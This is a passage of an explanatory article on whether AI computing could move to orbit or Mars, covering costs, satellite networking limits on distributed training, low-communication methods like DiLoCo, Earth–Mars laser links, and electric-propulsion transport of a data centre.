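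Independent estimates so far suggest that computing is cheaper on Earth than in orbit. Canales reviewed four cost models, which put orbital computing at roughly one and a half to more than three times the price of the same capacity on Earth. A buyer who could get no power on the ground might still accept paying 50 per cent more. Van Berkel supposes that Musk, who is optimistic about orbit, is also taking into account local opposition, property taxes and the long wait for permits and construction on Earth, which a comparison of equipment leaves out. Orbit could win customers while it is still more expensive if those delays lengthen, but it loses much of its appeal if utilities and regulators shorten them.

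SpaceX has described its prospects differently to different readers. It argued in its application to the FCC that its launch record made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative". In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (March 2026), it promised "unprecedented computing power in orbit" from abundant sunlight and radiative cooling. But it told investors in its May securities filing that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "involves unproven or new innovations, and may be difficult or impossible to determine". As van Berkel points out, that sentence casts doubt only on the date, not the feasibility. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast that orbit would become the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years".

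All these costs are per unit of computing power, and they assume that a chip in orbit does as much useful work as one on the ground. That assumption is reasonable for inference on a single satellite, but for training, which needs thousands of satellites to exchange results constantly, it depends on the links between them.

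## Running one computation on machines that are far apart

The time a message takes depends on both the delay and the bandwidth of the link:

transfer time = delay + amount of data ÷ bandwidth.

Suppose a satellite sends 1,000 bytes to another one 2,000 km away over a 100 Gb/s laser link. The signal takes 6.7 milliseconds to travel that distance, and transmitting the data adds less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. Sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model's weights involves the same travel delay plus 160 seconds of transmission. A shorter path would therefore speed up the small message, while sending the weights faster would take a faster link. Whether delay or bandwidth matters more depends on how much data a computation sends at a time, and on how long each machine can keep working before it needs a reply.

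### One step of training

In the most common way of dividing up training, called data parallelism, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. One step goes as follows:

1. Each group runs its text through its copy and measures how far the predictions were from the real text.
2. It then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, a list that gives, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the error.
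3. All the groups average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce.
4. Each group applies the average to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

No group can start step 4 until the average arrives, so the slowest group or link limits the speed of the whole run. The gradient has as many numbers as the model, so training a trillion-parameter model requires averaging 2 terabytes in every step. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. With 4 million tokens in each step, the run takes 5 million steps.

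Engineers also divide the model itself. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each multiplication and must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Because these exchanges are so frequent, engineers keep them within a rack or a small cluster, and only the averaging has to cross the whole machine.

Van Berkel uses a formula from IMEC, a Belgian electronics research institute, for the total time:

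T = 2L log(N) + 2K(N − 1) ÷ (N × B) + γ ÷ N

Here N is the number of machines, L the network delay, K the amount of data to average, B the bandwidth, and γ the computing work. The first term is the time added by network delay, and the second is the time added by limited bandwidth. Adding machines shrinks the third term, but the second stays close to 2K ÷ B however many there are. IMEC found that the delay term is negligible for training, though not for inference. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, communication took 20 to 50 per cent of the training time, depending on the generation of GPU.

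On Earth, the delay is small even across a continent. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each step would take nearly five seconds of computing, and the fibre would add 24 milliseconds of delay. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so the sites would need links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second to finish the averaging in about 0.2 seconds. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI puts the cost at $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Satellites cannot be connected by fibre, so matching one of those links would take 600 laser links of 10 Tb/s, or 60,000 at Starlink's 100 Gb/s.

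### Inference on a single satellite

Inference avoids most of this traffic. Van Berkel proposes running the whole job on one satellite. He thinks more efficient chips will soon make this possible even for a trillion-parameter model. The speed then depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their own memory, and a satellite performs as well as a rack on the ground. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes such a design, in which half-metre copper connections carry 800 Gb/s between parts of one large panel. Users would hardly notice the distance, since a signal takes only 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth in low orbit.

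A growing part of training also resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to favour the better attempts. The machines that produce the attempts can use a version of the model two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate computers in its INTELLECT-2 training run, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing as the training updates.

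Independent satellites could do this work for a model whose weights change on the ground. They would periodically need a new copy of the weights. In 2023, NASA's TBIRD experiment reached 200 Gb/s between orbit and the ground, and at that rate a 2-terabyte copy would take 80 seconds to send. Orbital computing could therefore contribute to training well before a constellation could train a model from scratch.

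### Eight thousand satellites instead of eight thousand racks

Training a model from scratch is especially hard to spread across distant machines. Van Berkel compares the 8,000 racks of a one-gigawatt data centre with 8,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each. He assumes that a satellite and a rack have equal computing power, so that only the networks differ.

The ground network is a Clos network, in which layers of switches provide many parallel paths between any two groups of racks. In orbit, each satellite has laser links only to its nearest neighbours, a few hundred metres away. Van Berkel considers a flat grid of 89 by 90 satellites with four links each, and a cube of 20 by 20 by 20 satellites with six links each. Extra links join opposite edges in both layouts.

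He compares them by their bisection bandwidth, which is the total capacity of the links between two halves of the network.

| | Ground network | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one link | 800 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Ground capacity is higher by | – | 12,880 times | 2,880 times |
| Delay of one link | 1 microsecond | 20 microseconds | 20 microseconds |
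| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |
| Delay is longer than on the ground by | – | 450 times | 150 times |

Training slows down by less than the bandwidth falls, because the ground network has capacity to spare. Van Berkel counts 6 operations per parameter for each token, and 12 bytes per parameter that must cross the middle of the network in each step. With a million tokens per step, the machine performs

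6 ÷ 12 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 operations for each byte that crosses.

Multiplying this by the bisection bandwidth gives the highest speed the network can support, which is 1.4 × 10^22 operations per second on the ground, 5 × 10^18 for the cube and 1.1 × 10^18 for the flat grid. The chips can perform about 2 × 10^21 useful operations per second in training. The ground network can support that speed, but training would run about 400 times slower on the cube and about 1,800 times slower on the flat grid. Common averaging methods send the data across the middle of the network more than once, which would lower these limits further.

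Van Berkel calls his model "rather crude" and the result "merely a rough indication". Two of the model's assumptions make orbit look worse than necessary. The first is a link speed of 100 Gb/s, which Starlink uses over thousands of kilometres. These satellites would be a few hundred metres apart, and Van Berkel also considers links of 10 Tb/s. The second is a step size of one million tokens. Epoch AI gives a maximum of 63 million for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and larger steps mean fewer exchanges for the same amount of text. The next table repeats the calculation with these values.

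| Link capacity | Tokens per step | Flat grid slower by | Cube slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 1 million | 1,800 times | 400 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 63 million | 28 times | 6 times |
| 10 Tb/s | 1 million | 18 times | 4 times |
| 10 Tb/s | 63 million | no slowdown | no slowdown |

The last row is too optimistic, because bisection bandwidth measures only the capacity across the middle of the network. By IMEC's formula, a satellite with a full copy of the model must send about 4 terabytes in every step. Sending that over four 10 Tb/s links takes 0.8 seconds, while the computing for 63 million tokens takes 0.2 seconds. Ground systems have the same problem and reduce it by spreading each copy over several racks, which requires fast links between those racks.

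Delay matters less than the table of networks suggests, because even 1,800 microseconds is only about 1 per cent of a 0.2-second step. Faster equipment could also reduce the delay. Light crosses 300 metres in one microsecond, so most of the assumed 20 microseconds per link must come from the equipment.

Building such a network would still be very hard. Operators would have to keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams on target, including those that join opposite edges of the formation. In a cube, some satellites could shade others from the Sun. Traffic would have to go around any failed satellite, and debris from a collision could destroy others nearby.

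Van Berkel also argues that larger satellites would not help, because having fewer satellites would mean fewer links between the two halves of the network. Adding satellites that carry only switches could imitate a Clos network. He finds it "not credible" that training leading models in orbit will be cost-effective within two to three years, and considers even ten years optimistic.

### Why satellites gain from flying close together

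The case for 10 Tb/s links comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km. The distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres during each orbit.

The satellites need very little propellant to hold this pattern. Each follows a slightly different orbit with the same period, so the group stretches and contracts twice per orbit and returns to its starting shape. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly disturbs the pattern. After a small adjustment to the formation, correcting that drift would take less than 3 metres per second of delta-v a year for every kilometre between a satellite and the formation's centre.

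Machines that are closer together can exchange data faster because a laser beam spreads as it travels. At 5,000 km, a beam from a 10 cm telescope is at least 95 metres in radius, and a 10 cm receiver catches at best 1.6 millionths of a watt from a 5-watt laser. That is enough for the receivers on today's long-distance links, which need about a millionth of a watt, but the much faster transceivers in ground data centres need hundreds of times more. Halving the distance quadruples the light received. Within about 300 km, there is enough light for 24 channels, each in a slightly different colour and carrying 400 Gb/s, for a total of 9.6 Tb/s.

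At distances below about 5 km, engineers can also place several beams side by side, because each one stays narrow enough to hit its own receiver. At 1.25 km, the space taken by one 10 cm telescope can hold four smaller ones, and at 320 metres it can hold 16. Each smaller telescope carries a full set of channels.

Google has demonstrated much less than this. Its researchers sent 800 Gb/s in each direction over a short path on a laboratory bench, where nothing moved. In orbit, a beam between telescopes 5 km apart must stay within about a millionth of a radian of its target. Existing satellite lasers point that accurately, but they have never done so among dozens of satellites flying close together.

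Even if each of the 81 satellites carried a rack's worth of chips, the formation would have only about 1 per cent of the reference data centre's power. It could still perform about 1.7 × 10^26 useful operations in 100 days, roughly a third of what Epoch AI's figures imply was used to train Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. In Google's flat design the number of satellites grows with the square of the radius, so the 8,000 or so needed to match the data centre's power would require a radius of about 10 km.

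### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers can also change the training method so that it needs less communication. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site starts from the same weights and trains alone for a fixed number of steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones and shares the difference. The sites average these differences, and a second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. This optimiser has momentum, so it carries part of earlier updates into the next one. All the sites then start again from the updated weights.

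Averaging only once every H local steps cuts traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the DiLoCo team could use up to 500 local steps with only a small loss in quality. In van Berkel's first case, averaging once every 500 steps would cut the flat grid's slowdown from a factor of 1,800 to about four and remove the cube's. Van Berkel sees "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce" and does not consider DiLoCo, which still uses all-reduce but far less often.

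While the sites work alone, their copies of the model diverge, and an average of separately trained copies is a little worse than one model trained on all the text. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the main weakness of the method and looks for better ways to combine the copies. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality as with one. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six, though nobody has tested anything close to that many.

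Grouping the satellites would reduce the loss. About 99 formations of 81 satellites would contain as many satellites as van Berkel's grid, and each formation could train as one site. The same trend then gives a factor of about 2.5. With 4 million tokens per step, a formation would take about 10 minutes to train a trillion-parameter model for 500 steps. Sending the update at 4 bits per value would take 40 seconds over a single 100 Gb/s link. The satellites within each formation would still need Google's much faster links.

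Newer versions of DiLoCo remove much of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. Together with 4-bit updates, this reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI. Factored Gossip DiLoCo (2026) replaces the exact average with an approximate one, so sites wait less and tolerate more failed connections.

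In Streaming DiLoCo, one stalled site can still hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each site continue at its own pace. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. With eight sites, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, about ten times the rate implied by Meta's Llama 3 report. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that continues without its failed parts. The method would suit satellites, which nobody can repair, and the team cites Suncatcher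 as a setting where such methods may become necessary.

The largest real test so far used ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants at a time. Each participant had at least eight GPUs and computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between exchanges. It then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 to record its position. This made the update 146 times smaller than a full update at 32 bits per value. Each participant saved what it had left out and added it to later updates.

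An exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 against 84.3. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the method itself reduces quality.

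Updates may shrink further. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo over long fibre links and found that 5 bits per value were enough for a tiny model trained to completion. Missing 2 per cent of the exchanges did little harm. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated even 1 bit per value early in training, but errors in the few bits that set the scale of each block of numbers ended the run. No one yet knows how much precision a large model needs late in training.

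All of these tests are small by current standards. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that internet training runs were growing 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs were growing fivefold. It considers much larger internet runs technically feasible, and its main doubt is whether volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips. The owner of thousands of computing satellites would already have them. Low-communication training therefore weakens van Berkel's conclusion considerably, because it could cut the penalty for training in orbit from a factor of hundreds to a factor of a few. That penalty would come on top of the higher cost of orbital computing, so the ground would keep its advantage for training.

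### How delay limits the size of a model

Developers can trade bandwidth against efficiency, but delay puts a firm ceiling on what they can train in a fixed time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates it for a machine that uses tensor parallelism throughout. In each step, the data passes forwards and backwards through every layer of the model, with two multiplications per layer and an exchange after each. The largest possible number of parameters, N, is then

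N = training time × tokens per step ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay).

The 80 is the product of four exchanges per layer and 20 tokens per parameter. For a three-month training run with 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters. Training such a model would take 2 × 10^31 operations, about 40,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. Limits on memory and network bandwidth begin to waste computing power in much smaller training runs, at around 2 × 10^28 operations, or 3 × 10^30 if developers can increase the tokens per step faster than Epoch AI assumed.

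The maximum model size is inversely proportional to the delay. With the 1.3-second delay between the Earth and the Moon, it falls to less than 3 billion parameters. Between the Earth and Mars at their closest, it is about 20 million, which is far too small for a useful language model, so splitting the layers of one model between planets is impractical.

Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, but even that is too frequent for training between the Earth and Mars. A trillion-parameter run with 5 million steps would spend 74 days waiting for signals between the Earth and the Moon. Between the Earth and Mars, it would wait 29 years when the planets are closest and more than 200 years when they are farthest apart, whatever the bandwidth. Training across planets would have to use a method that exchanges data less often, such as DiLoCo.

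### Training one model on Earth and Mars

Suppose one data centre on Earth and another on Mars use DiLoCo to train a trillion-parameter model together for 100 days. In each exchange, the two centres simultaneously send each other a 2-terabyte update.

The best evidence on link speeds comes from NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications experiment, a laser terminal on the Psyche spacecraft. JPL's *NASA’s Optical Comms Demo Transmits Data Over 140 Million Miles* (2024) gives a maximum of 25 Mb/s from a distance of 226 million km, which is typical of the distance to Mars. One update then takes

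16 trillion bits ÷ 25 million bits per second = 640,000 seconds,

or 7.4 days. The two sites could complete 13 exchanges in 100 days. A signal takes only 12.6 minutes to cover that distance, so delay alone would allow about 11,500.

With 13 exchanges, each site would train alone for about 385,000 steps at a time, hundreds of times longer than the 500 steps in the DiLoCo tests. With 11,500 exchanges, it would train alone for about 435 steps at a time. The delay to Mars is therefore compatible with a known training method, but the bandwidth is far too low. The next table shows how much it would help to shrink the updates and use faster links. Only the last row includes the delay.

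| Link and update | Time per update | Exchanges in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Mb/s, 16 bits per value | 7.4 days | 13 |
| 25 Mb/s, 4 bits per value | 1.9 days | 54 |
| 267 Mb/s, 16 bits per value | 17 hours | 144 |
| 25 Mb/s, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 2.4 hours | 985 |
| 25 Gb/s, 16 bits per value | 11 minutes | 13,500 |
| Delay alone, at 226 million km | 12.6 minutes | 11,500 |

The terminal's maximum rate was 267 Mb/s. According to Fibre Systems' *NASA’s laser comms demo makes deep space record, completes first phase*, it still reached that rate at 33 million miles (53 million km), about as close as Mars ever comes to Earth. Earth passes Mars about every 26 months, but the planets come that close only once every 15 to 17 years.

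These figures assume a link that works continuously in both directions, which NASA's experiment was not designed to provide. It sent data to Earth quickly, but JPL's *Deep Space Optical Communications (DSOC)* describes the data sent the other way as low-rate. The main receiver on Earth was the 5-metre telescope at Palomar in California, and Mars would need a comparable receiver. Clouds, storms and wildfires interrupted the experiment. JPL's *NASA’s Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025) puts the total received in 65 sessions over nearly two years at 13.6 terabits (1.7 terabytes), which is less than one update.

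Engineers know how to build faster links. Doubling the width of either telescope quadruples the light received, as does quadrupling the laser's power. A transmitting telescope four times as wide with a laser 60 times as powerful would come close to the thousandfold increase in the table. Relay satellites above the clouds would keep the link open in bad weather. At about 21 Gb/s, sending an update would take no longer than the signal's journey, and with Covenant-72B's compression, 0.3 Gb/s would be enough. Increasing the bandwidth further would save less and less time, because the signal would still take 12.6 minutes to arrive.

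The sites would then have to wait or work with old information. If they computed for 14 minutes and waited 13 for each exchange, they would be idle nearly half the time. They could instead keep training and apply each update late, but it would arrive more than 400 steps out of date, while Decoupled DiLoCo's tests allowed for two steps.

A trillion parameters is also small for machines of this size. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the reference data centre could train a model of about 12 trillion parameters in 100 days. One uncompressed update would then be 24 terabytes and take 89 days to send at 25 Mb/s.

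Training the model on Earth and sending the finished weights would be much simpler, because it takes only one transfer. At 25 Mb/s, a data centre on Mars could be running a new trillion-parameter model about a week after its release on Earth, or within two days if the weights were compressed to 4 bits each.

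## Moving a data centre to another planet

A data centre on Mars could receive a new model within days, but someone would first have to ship its chips, solar panels and radiators there. Existing engines could in principle move 10,000 tonnes that far. Mars gets less sunlight than Earth orbit and offers no better cooling, so whether a data centre there is worthwhile depends on who would use it.

### The route and the wait

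A spacecraft leaving Earth shares the planet's speed of 30 km per second around the Sun. The Hohmann transfer, the route to Mars that needs the least fuel, adds enough speed to stretch the spacecraft's path into an ellipse that touches Mars's orbit on the far side of the Sun. The trip covers half of the ellipse and takes about 259 days. A forum post by keermalec, in *Continuous low-thrust to Mars*, gives the speed changes as 2.93 km per second at Earth's orbit and 2.64 at Mars's, and the standard orbital formulas give the same values.

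Mars has to reach the meeting point at the same time as the spacecraft, so it must be about 44 degrees ahead of Earth at departure. That happens every 26 months. According to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, Musk usually assumes a six-month trip, which takes more propellant but doesn't remove the wait for this alignment.

The figures from the forum leave out the gravity of the two planets. A chemical rocket in orbit 600 km above Earth needs a total of 3.5 km per second of extra speed to leave for Mars. The total is this low because the engine burns for only a few minutes, while the craft is moving fastest and extra speed adds the most energy. Braking into a low orbit around Mars takes another 2.1 km per second, but a craft with a heat shield can use the atmosphere for most of the braking.

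The Moon has no atmosphere to slow a lander, so engines must provide the entire velocity change of about 6 km per second needed to land there from low Earth orbit. A Mars lander can use the atmosphere to brake, and its engines may need to provide less than 5 km per second. But the Moon is faster to reach, and Musk says there is a launch opportunity every 10 days and the trip takes two days.

### Turning the data centre into its own engine

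Electric thrusters accelerate a charged gas to much higher speeds than combustion can, so they need little propellant. Their thrust is too weak to lift anything off a planet. NASA favours solar-electric propulsion for trips that need a high delta-v and allow enough time for a low-thrust engine to provide it. The main obstacle is usually the weight of the power supply. A gigawatt solar-powered data centre already carries that supply, and can switch off its chips to power its thrusters.

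A spacecraft with a low-thrust engine needs a higher delta-v because it cannot make its whole departure burn close to Earth. It spirals outwards for weeks, which takes about 7.6 km per second from a 600 km orbit. Moving from Earth's path around the Sun to Mars's takes another 5.6 km per second, for a total of 13.2. The forum post mistakenly counts only the 5.6 for a low-thrust trip, which leaves out more than half of the total. Spiralling down to a low orbit around Mars adds 3.4 km per second.

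The rocket equation gives the propellant for the light reference data centre:

| Trip from low Earth orbit | Delta-v, km per second | Exhaust speed, km per second | Propellant for 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, to reach Mars without braking | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11,800 tonnes |
| Chemical, to low Mars orbit | 5.6 | 4.5 | 24,700 tonnes |
| Electric, to travel alongside Mars | 13.2 | 29.4 | 5,700 tonnes |
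| Electric, to low Mars orbit | 16.6 | 29.4 | 7,600 tonnes |

The time depends on the thrust. If the thrusters turn 60 per cent of the electricity into motion of the exhaust, then

thrust = 2 × efficiency × power ÷ exhaust speed
= 2 × 0.6 × 1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 29,400 metres per second
= 41,000 newtons.

One of Starship's engines produces more than 50 times as much thrust. Dividing the smaller thrust by the exhaust speed gives a propellant flow of 1.39 kg per second, so 5,670 tonnes last 4.1 million seconds, or 47 days. The heavy data centre would need twice as much propellant and time.

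These are only the days of thrust. The craft thrusts for 30 days to spiral away from Earth and about 10 more to enter the transfer path, coasts for months, then thrusts again near Mars. The whole trip takes about 290 days.

The assumed thruster performance is realistic. *A Survey of Propulsion Options for Cargo and Piloted Missions to Mars* (Sankaran, Cassady and colleagues, 2003) covers only thrusters that laboratories had run and measured. One of them, NASA's 457M, used 75 kilowatts at 58 per cent efficiency, with an exhaust speed of 28.4 km per second. A gigawatt would power about 13,300 of them.

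The same study found much longer trips of 530 to 570 days with this type of thruster. It allowed 300 days for the journey around the Sun, and the spirals at either end took most of the rest. Each of its cargo ships had 150 kilowatts to move 9 tonnes of payload and 7 or 8 tonnes of propellant. SpaceX's AI1 satellite has the same peak power and weighs about two tonnes. The data centre is faster because it has about seven times as much power per tonne at departure.

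Sankaran and colleagues also list a bismuth thruster with an exhaust speed of 78 km per second and an efficiency of 70 per cent. Their cargo ship had too little power to cross in 300 days with this thruster. The data centre could use it to cut its propellant to about 1,800 tonnes, but would have to thrust at full power for 93 days.

### What the simple calculation omits

Thrusters add relatively little mass. Sankaran and colleagues assumed 0.35 kg per kilowatt for their crewed mission, which would be 350 tonnes for a gigawatt. The argon thruster on SpaceX's Starlink V2 satellites weighs 2.1 kg and draws 4.2 kilowatts, which is equivalent to 500 tonnes per gigawatt. Power electronics, tanks and pipes would add more. If the complete system weighed 1,500 tonnes, the propellant and the days of thrust would both rise by 15 per cent.

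The choice of propellant matters more. Many electric thrusters use xenon, but the world produces only tens of tonnes of it a year, so 5,700 tonnes would take about a century to produce. Argon makes up nearly 1 per cent of the air and is cheap. With the Starlink thruster's efficiency of 50 per cent and exhaust speed of 24.5 km per second, the trip would take 7,100 tonnes of argon and 50 days of thrust. Lifting the argon to low orbit would take 71 more Starship flights at 100 tonnes each, compared with 118 for the chemical departure.

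Sunlight is weaker at Mars, where the panels produce only 43 per cent of the power they produce near Earth, so the final burn takes about 18 days instead of eight. This raises the total thrust time from 47 days to nearly 58. Spiralling down to a low Mars orbit would then take another 24 days.

During the slow spiral, the chips would also spend nearly three weeks in the Van Allen belts, where Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles. Google's radiation tests assumed an orbit below the belts, so they cannot show how much damage the chips would suffer there.

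The structure also has to withstand the thrust. The acceleration never exceeds 0.004 metres per second squared, less than a two-thousandth of Earth's gravity. But the load on very light panels would still be more than a thousand times the pressure of sunlight, and a single structure 1.6 km wide could start to sway. Using thousands of separate satellites would avoid this. Each AI1 would need about 6 newtons of thrust, which two of NASA's 75-kilowatt thrusters could supply.

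Landing is harder than any of this. Thin panels would burn or tear in the Martian atmosphere, so crews or robots would have to pack the data centre into landers and assemble it on the ground. This estimate assumes that each Starship carries 100 tonnes of cargo, weighs 150 tonnes empty and keeps 50 tonnes of propellant for landing. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 km per second, it needs about 470 tonnes of propellant to leave Earth orbit, or five tanker flights. The light data centre would take 100 landers and 500 tankers. Those 600 launches would take about four years at the 145 a year that US permits now allow. Night and dust would also reduce the panels' output on the surface.

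### Sunlight at a distance

Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius, so at twice the distance from the Sun, each square metre receives a quarter as much. The next table applies this rule to the light data centre. Its last two columns assume that the owner adds enough panels to restore the full gigawatt, at 1.7 kg per square metre, the very low figure implied by SpaceX's mass target.

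| Location | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Sunlight, watts per m² | Power without extra panels | Panel area for 1 gigawatt | Total mass | Specific power, kW per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 1 | 1,360 | 1,000 MW | 2.5 km² | 10,000 tonnes | 100 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 590 | 430 MW | 5.8 km² | 15,600 tonnes | 64 |
| Asteroid belt (Ceres) | 2.77 | 180 | 130 MW | 19 km² | 38,000 tonnes | 26 |
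| Jupiter | 5.20 | 50 | 37 MW | 68 km² | 121,000 tonnes | 8 |

Without extra panels, more than half of the chips would be idle at Mars and nearly all of them at Jupiter. Solar power is still workable at Mars, but at Jupiter the panels would weigh about 20 times as much as everything else.

A nuclear reactor gives the same power at any distance from the Sun. Sankaran and colleagues assumed a power supply of 4 kg per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt plant would weigh 4,000 tonnes, slightly less than the equivalent solar panels near Earth. No space reactor has come close to being that light. NASA's Kilopower was designed to produce 10 kilowatts from about 1.5 tonnes, or 150 kg per kilowatt. Solar panels at Jupiter would weigh 115 kg per kilowatt, which is not much less.

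### What a computer would gain from going

Moving a data centre to the outer solar system would do little to help it shed a gigawatt of heat, because a radiator near Earth that faces away from the Sun and the Earth is already exposed to a sky at about 3 K. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits the Sun only 1.5 million km from Earth, and its mirrors stay below 60 K behind a sunshade. Moving farther out would reduce the infrared radiation a radiator absorbs from the Earth, but a data centre would only have to leave low Earth orbit to get that benefit.

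A colder computer could also, in principle, do more with each joule, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum energy proportional to temperature, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. At 340 K, that minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The reference data centre's racks use 2.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, about 70 million times as much. Even if each operation erases thousands of bits, the chips use more than 10,000 times the minimum, so better chips would save far more energy than a colder location.

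Running cold also requires a much larger radiator. A radiator at 100 K gives off less than a hundredth of the heat it would at 340 K, so the reference data centre would need about 98 square kilometres of radiator instead of 0.73.

An orbit around the Sun at Earth's distance would provide full sunlight and plenty of room, and a chemical rocket could reach it from low Earth orbit by adding 3.1 km per second to its speed. A company that only wanted more power for its chips would therefore have no reason to go on to Mars. But people or robots on Mars would wait between six and 44 minutes for an answer from Earth, so nearby computers would be useful to them. Some owners might also want a backup that would survive a disaster on Earth. If factories on Mars could one day make most of a data centre, they would save the cost of shipping those parts from Earth.

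### Sending the machine or sending the model

For those local users, the choice is between new hardware and new software:

| Cargo | Mass | Time in transit | Already needed at Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | none | about a week at 25 Mb/s | receiver, power and about five racks |
| Five racks, as satellites | 6–12 tonnes | about 9 months | nothing, but 2.3 times the panel area for full power |
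| Light reference data centre | 10,000 tonnes, plus 5,700 of propellant | about 10 months | nothing, but extra panels for full power |
| Heavy reference data centre | 20,000 tonnes, plus 11,300 of propellant | 10 to 11 months | nothing, but extra panels for full power |

The hardware may also have to wait up to 26 months for a launch window, while a developer can transmit the weights on almost any day. Once the first computers arrive, the developer could send them an improved model every few weeks. But with a five-year satellite life, the light data centre would need about 4,300 tonnes of replacements at every window, and missing one would leave it with ageing chips for another two years.

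This speed is not yet available, because Mars has no computer that could run such a model. The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, has 2 gigabytes of flash memory and a processor far slower than a phone's. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would need a thousand times as much memory.

A spacecraft can sometimes deliver more data than a radio or laser link could send during the trip. Over a 259-day trip, a continuous 25 Mb/s link would carry about 70 terabytes. A few solid-state drives weighing less than a kilogram in total could hold more. A sensible first shipment would include a large library of models and data, and the link would then supply updates.

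### What has landed, and when Starship might follow

Perseverance is also the heaviest rover to have landed on Mars, at just over one tonne. All the working landers and rovers that space agencies have put on the planet weigh less than 10 tonnes together, and the light reference data centre weighs more than a thousand times as much. It is a large cargo even for Earth orbit. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus gives a total of about 7,400 tonnes, apparently for everything the company has launched since 2023.

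SpaceX's plans far exceed this record. In May 2025 Musk proposed sending 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each with 300 tons of payload, according to The Space Review. Together they would carry 150,000 tons, 15 times the mass of the light data centre. If SpaceX could do this, transport would no longer rule out a large data centre on Mars.

However, the company has repeatedly postponed even the first landing. Musk's 2016 plan had an uncrewed cargo flight leaving as early as 2018, according to Au (2026) in *Mars on Hold*. He later spoke of sending five uncrewed Starships in 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. *Musk says SpaceX focus is on the moon rather than Mars* reports that in 2025 he put the chance of making the 2026 launch window at "50-50", because SpaceX first had to work out how to refuel Starship in orbit. SpaceX had still not transferred propellant between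 ships by February 2026, when Musk announced that a city on the Moon would come first.

Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of Mars settlement, called that change "a huge mistake", citing the Moon's lack of resources and the propulsion it demands. Starship reached orbit in September, but *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported in October that it still had to demonstrate major capabilities before full missions to the Moon or Mars.

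Musk now hopes for an uncrewed Mars landing in five to six years, after a Moon landing in late 2028. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reported this on 7 December, summarising a podcast interview. Only the launch window around the start of 2031 fits that timing, since a ship that left in the next window would not arrive until late 2033.

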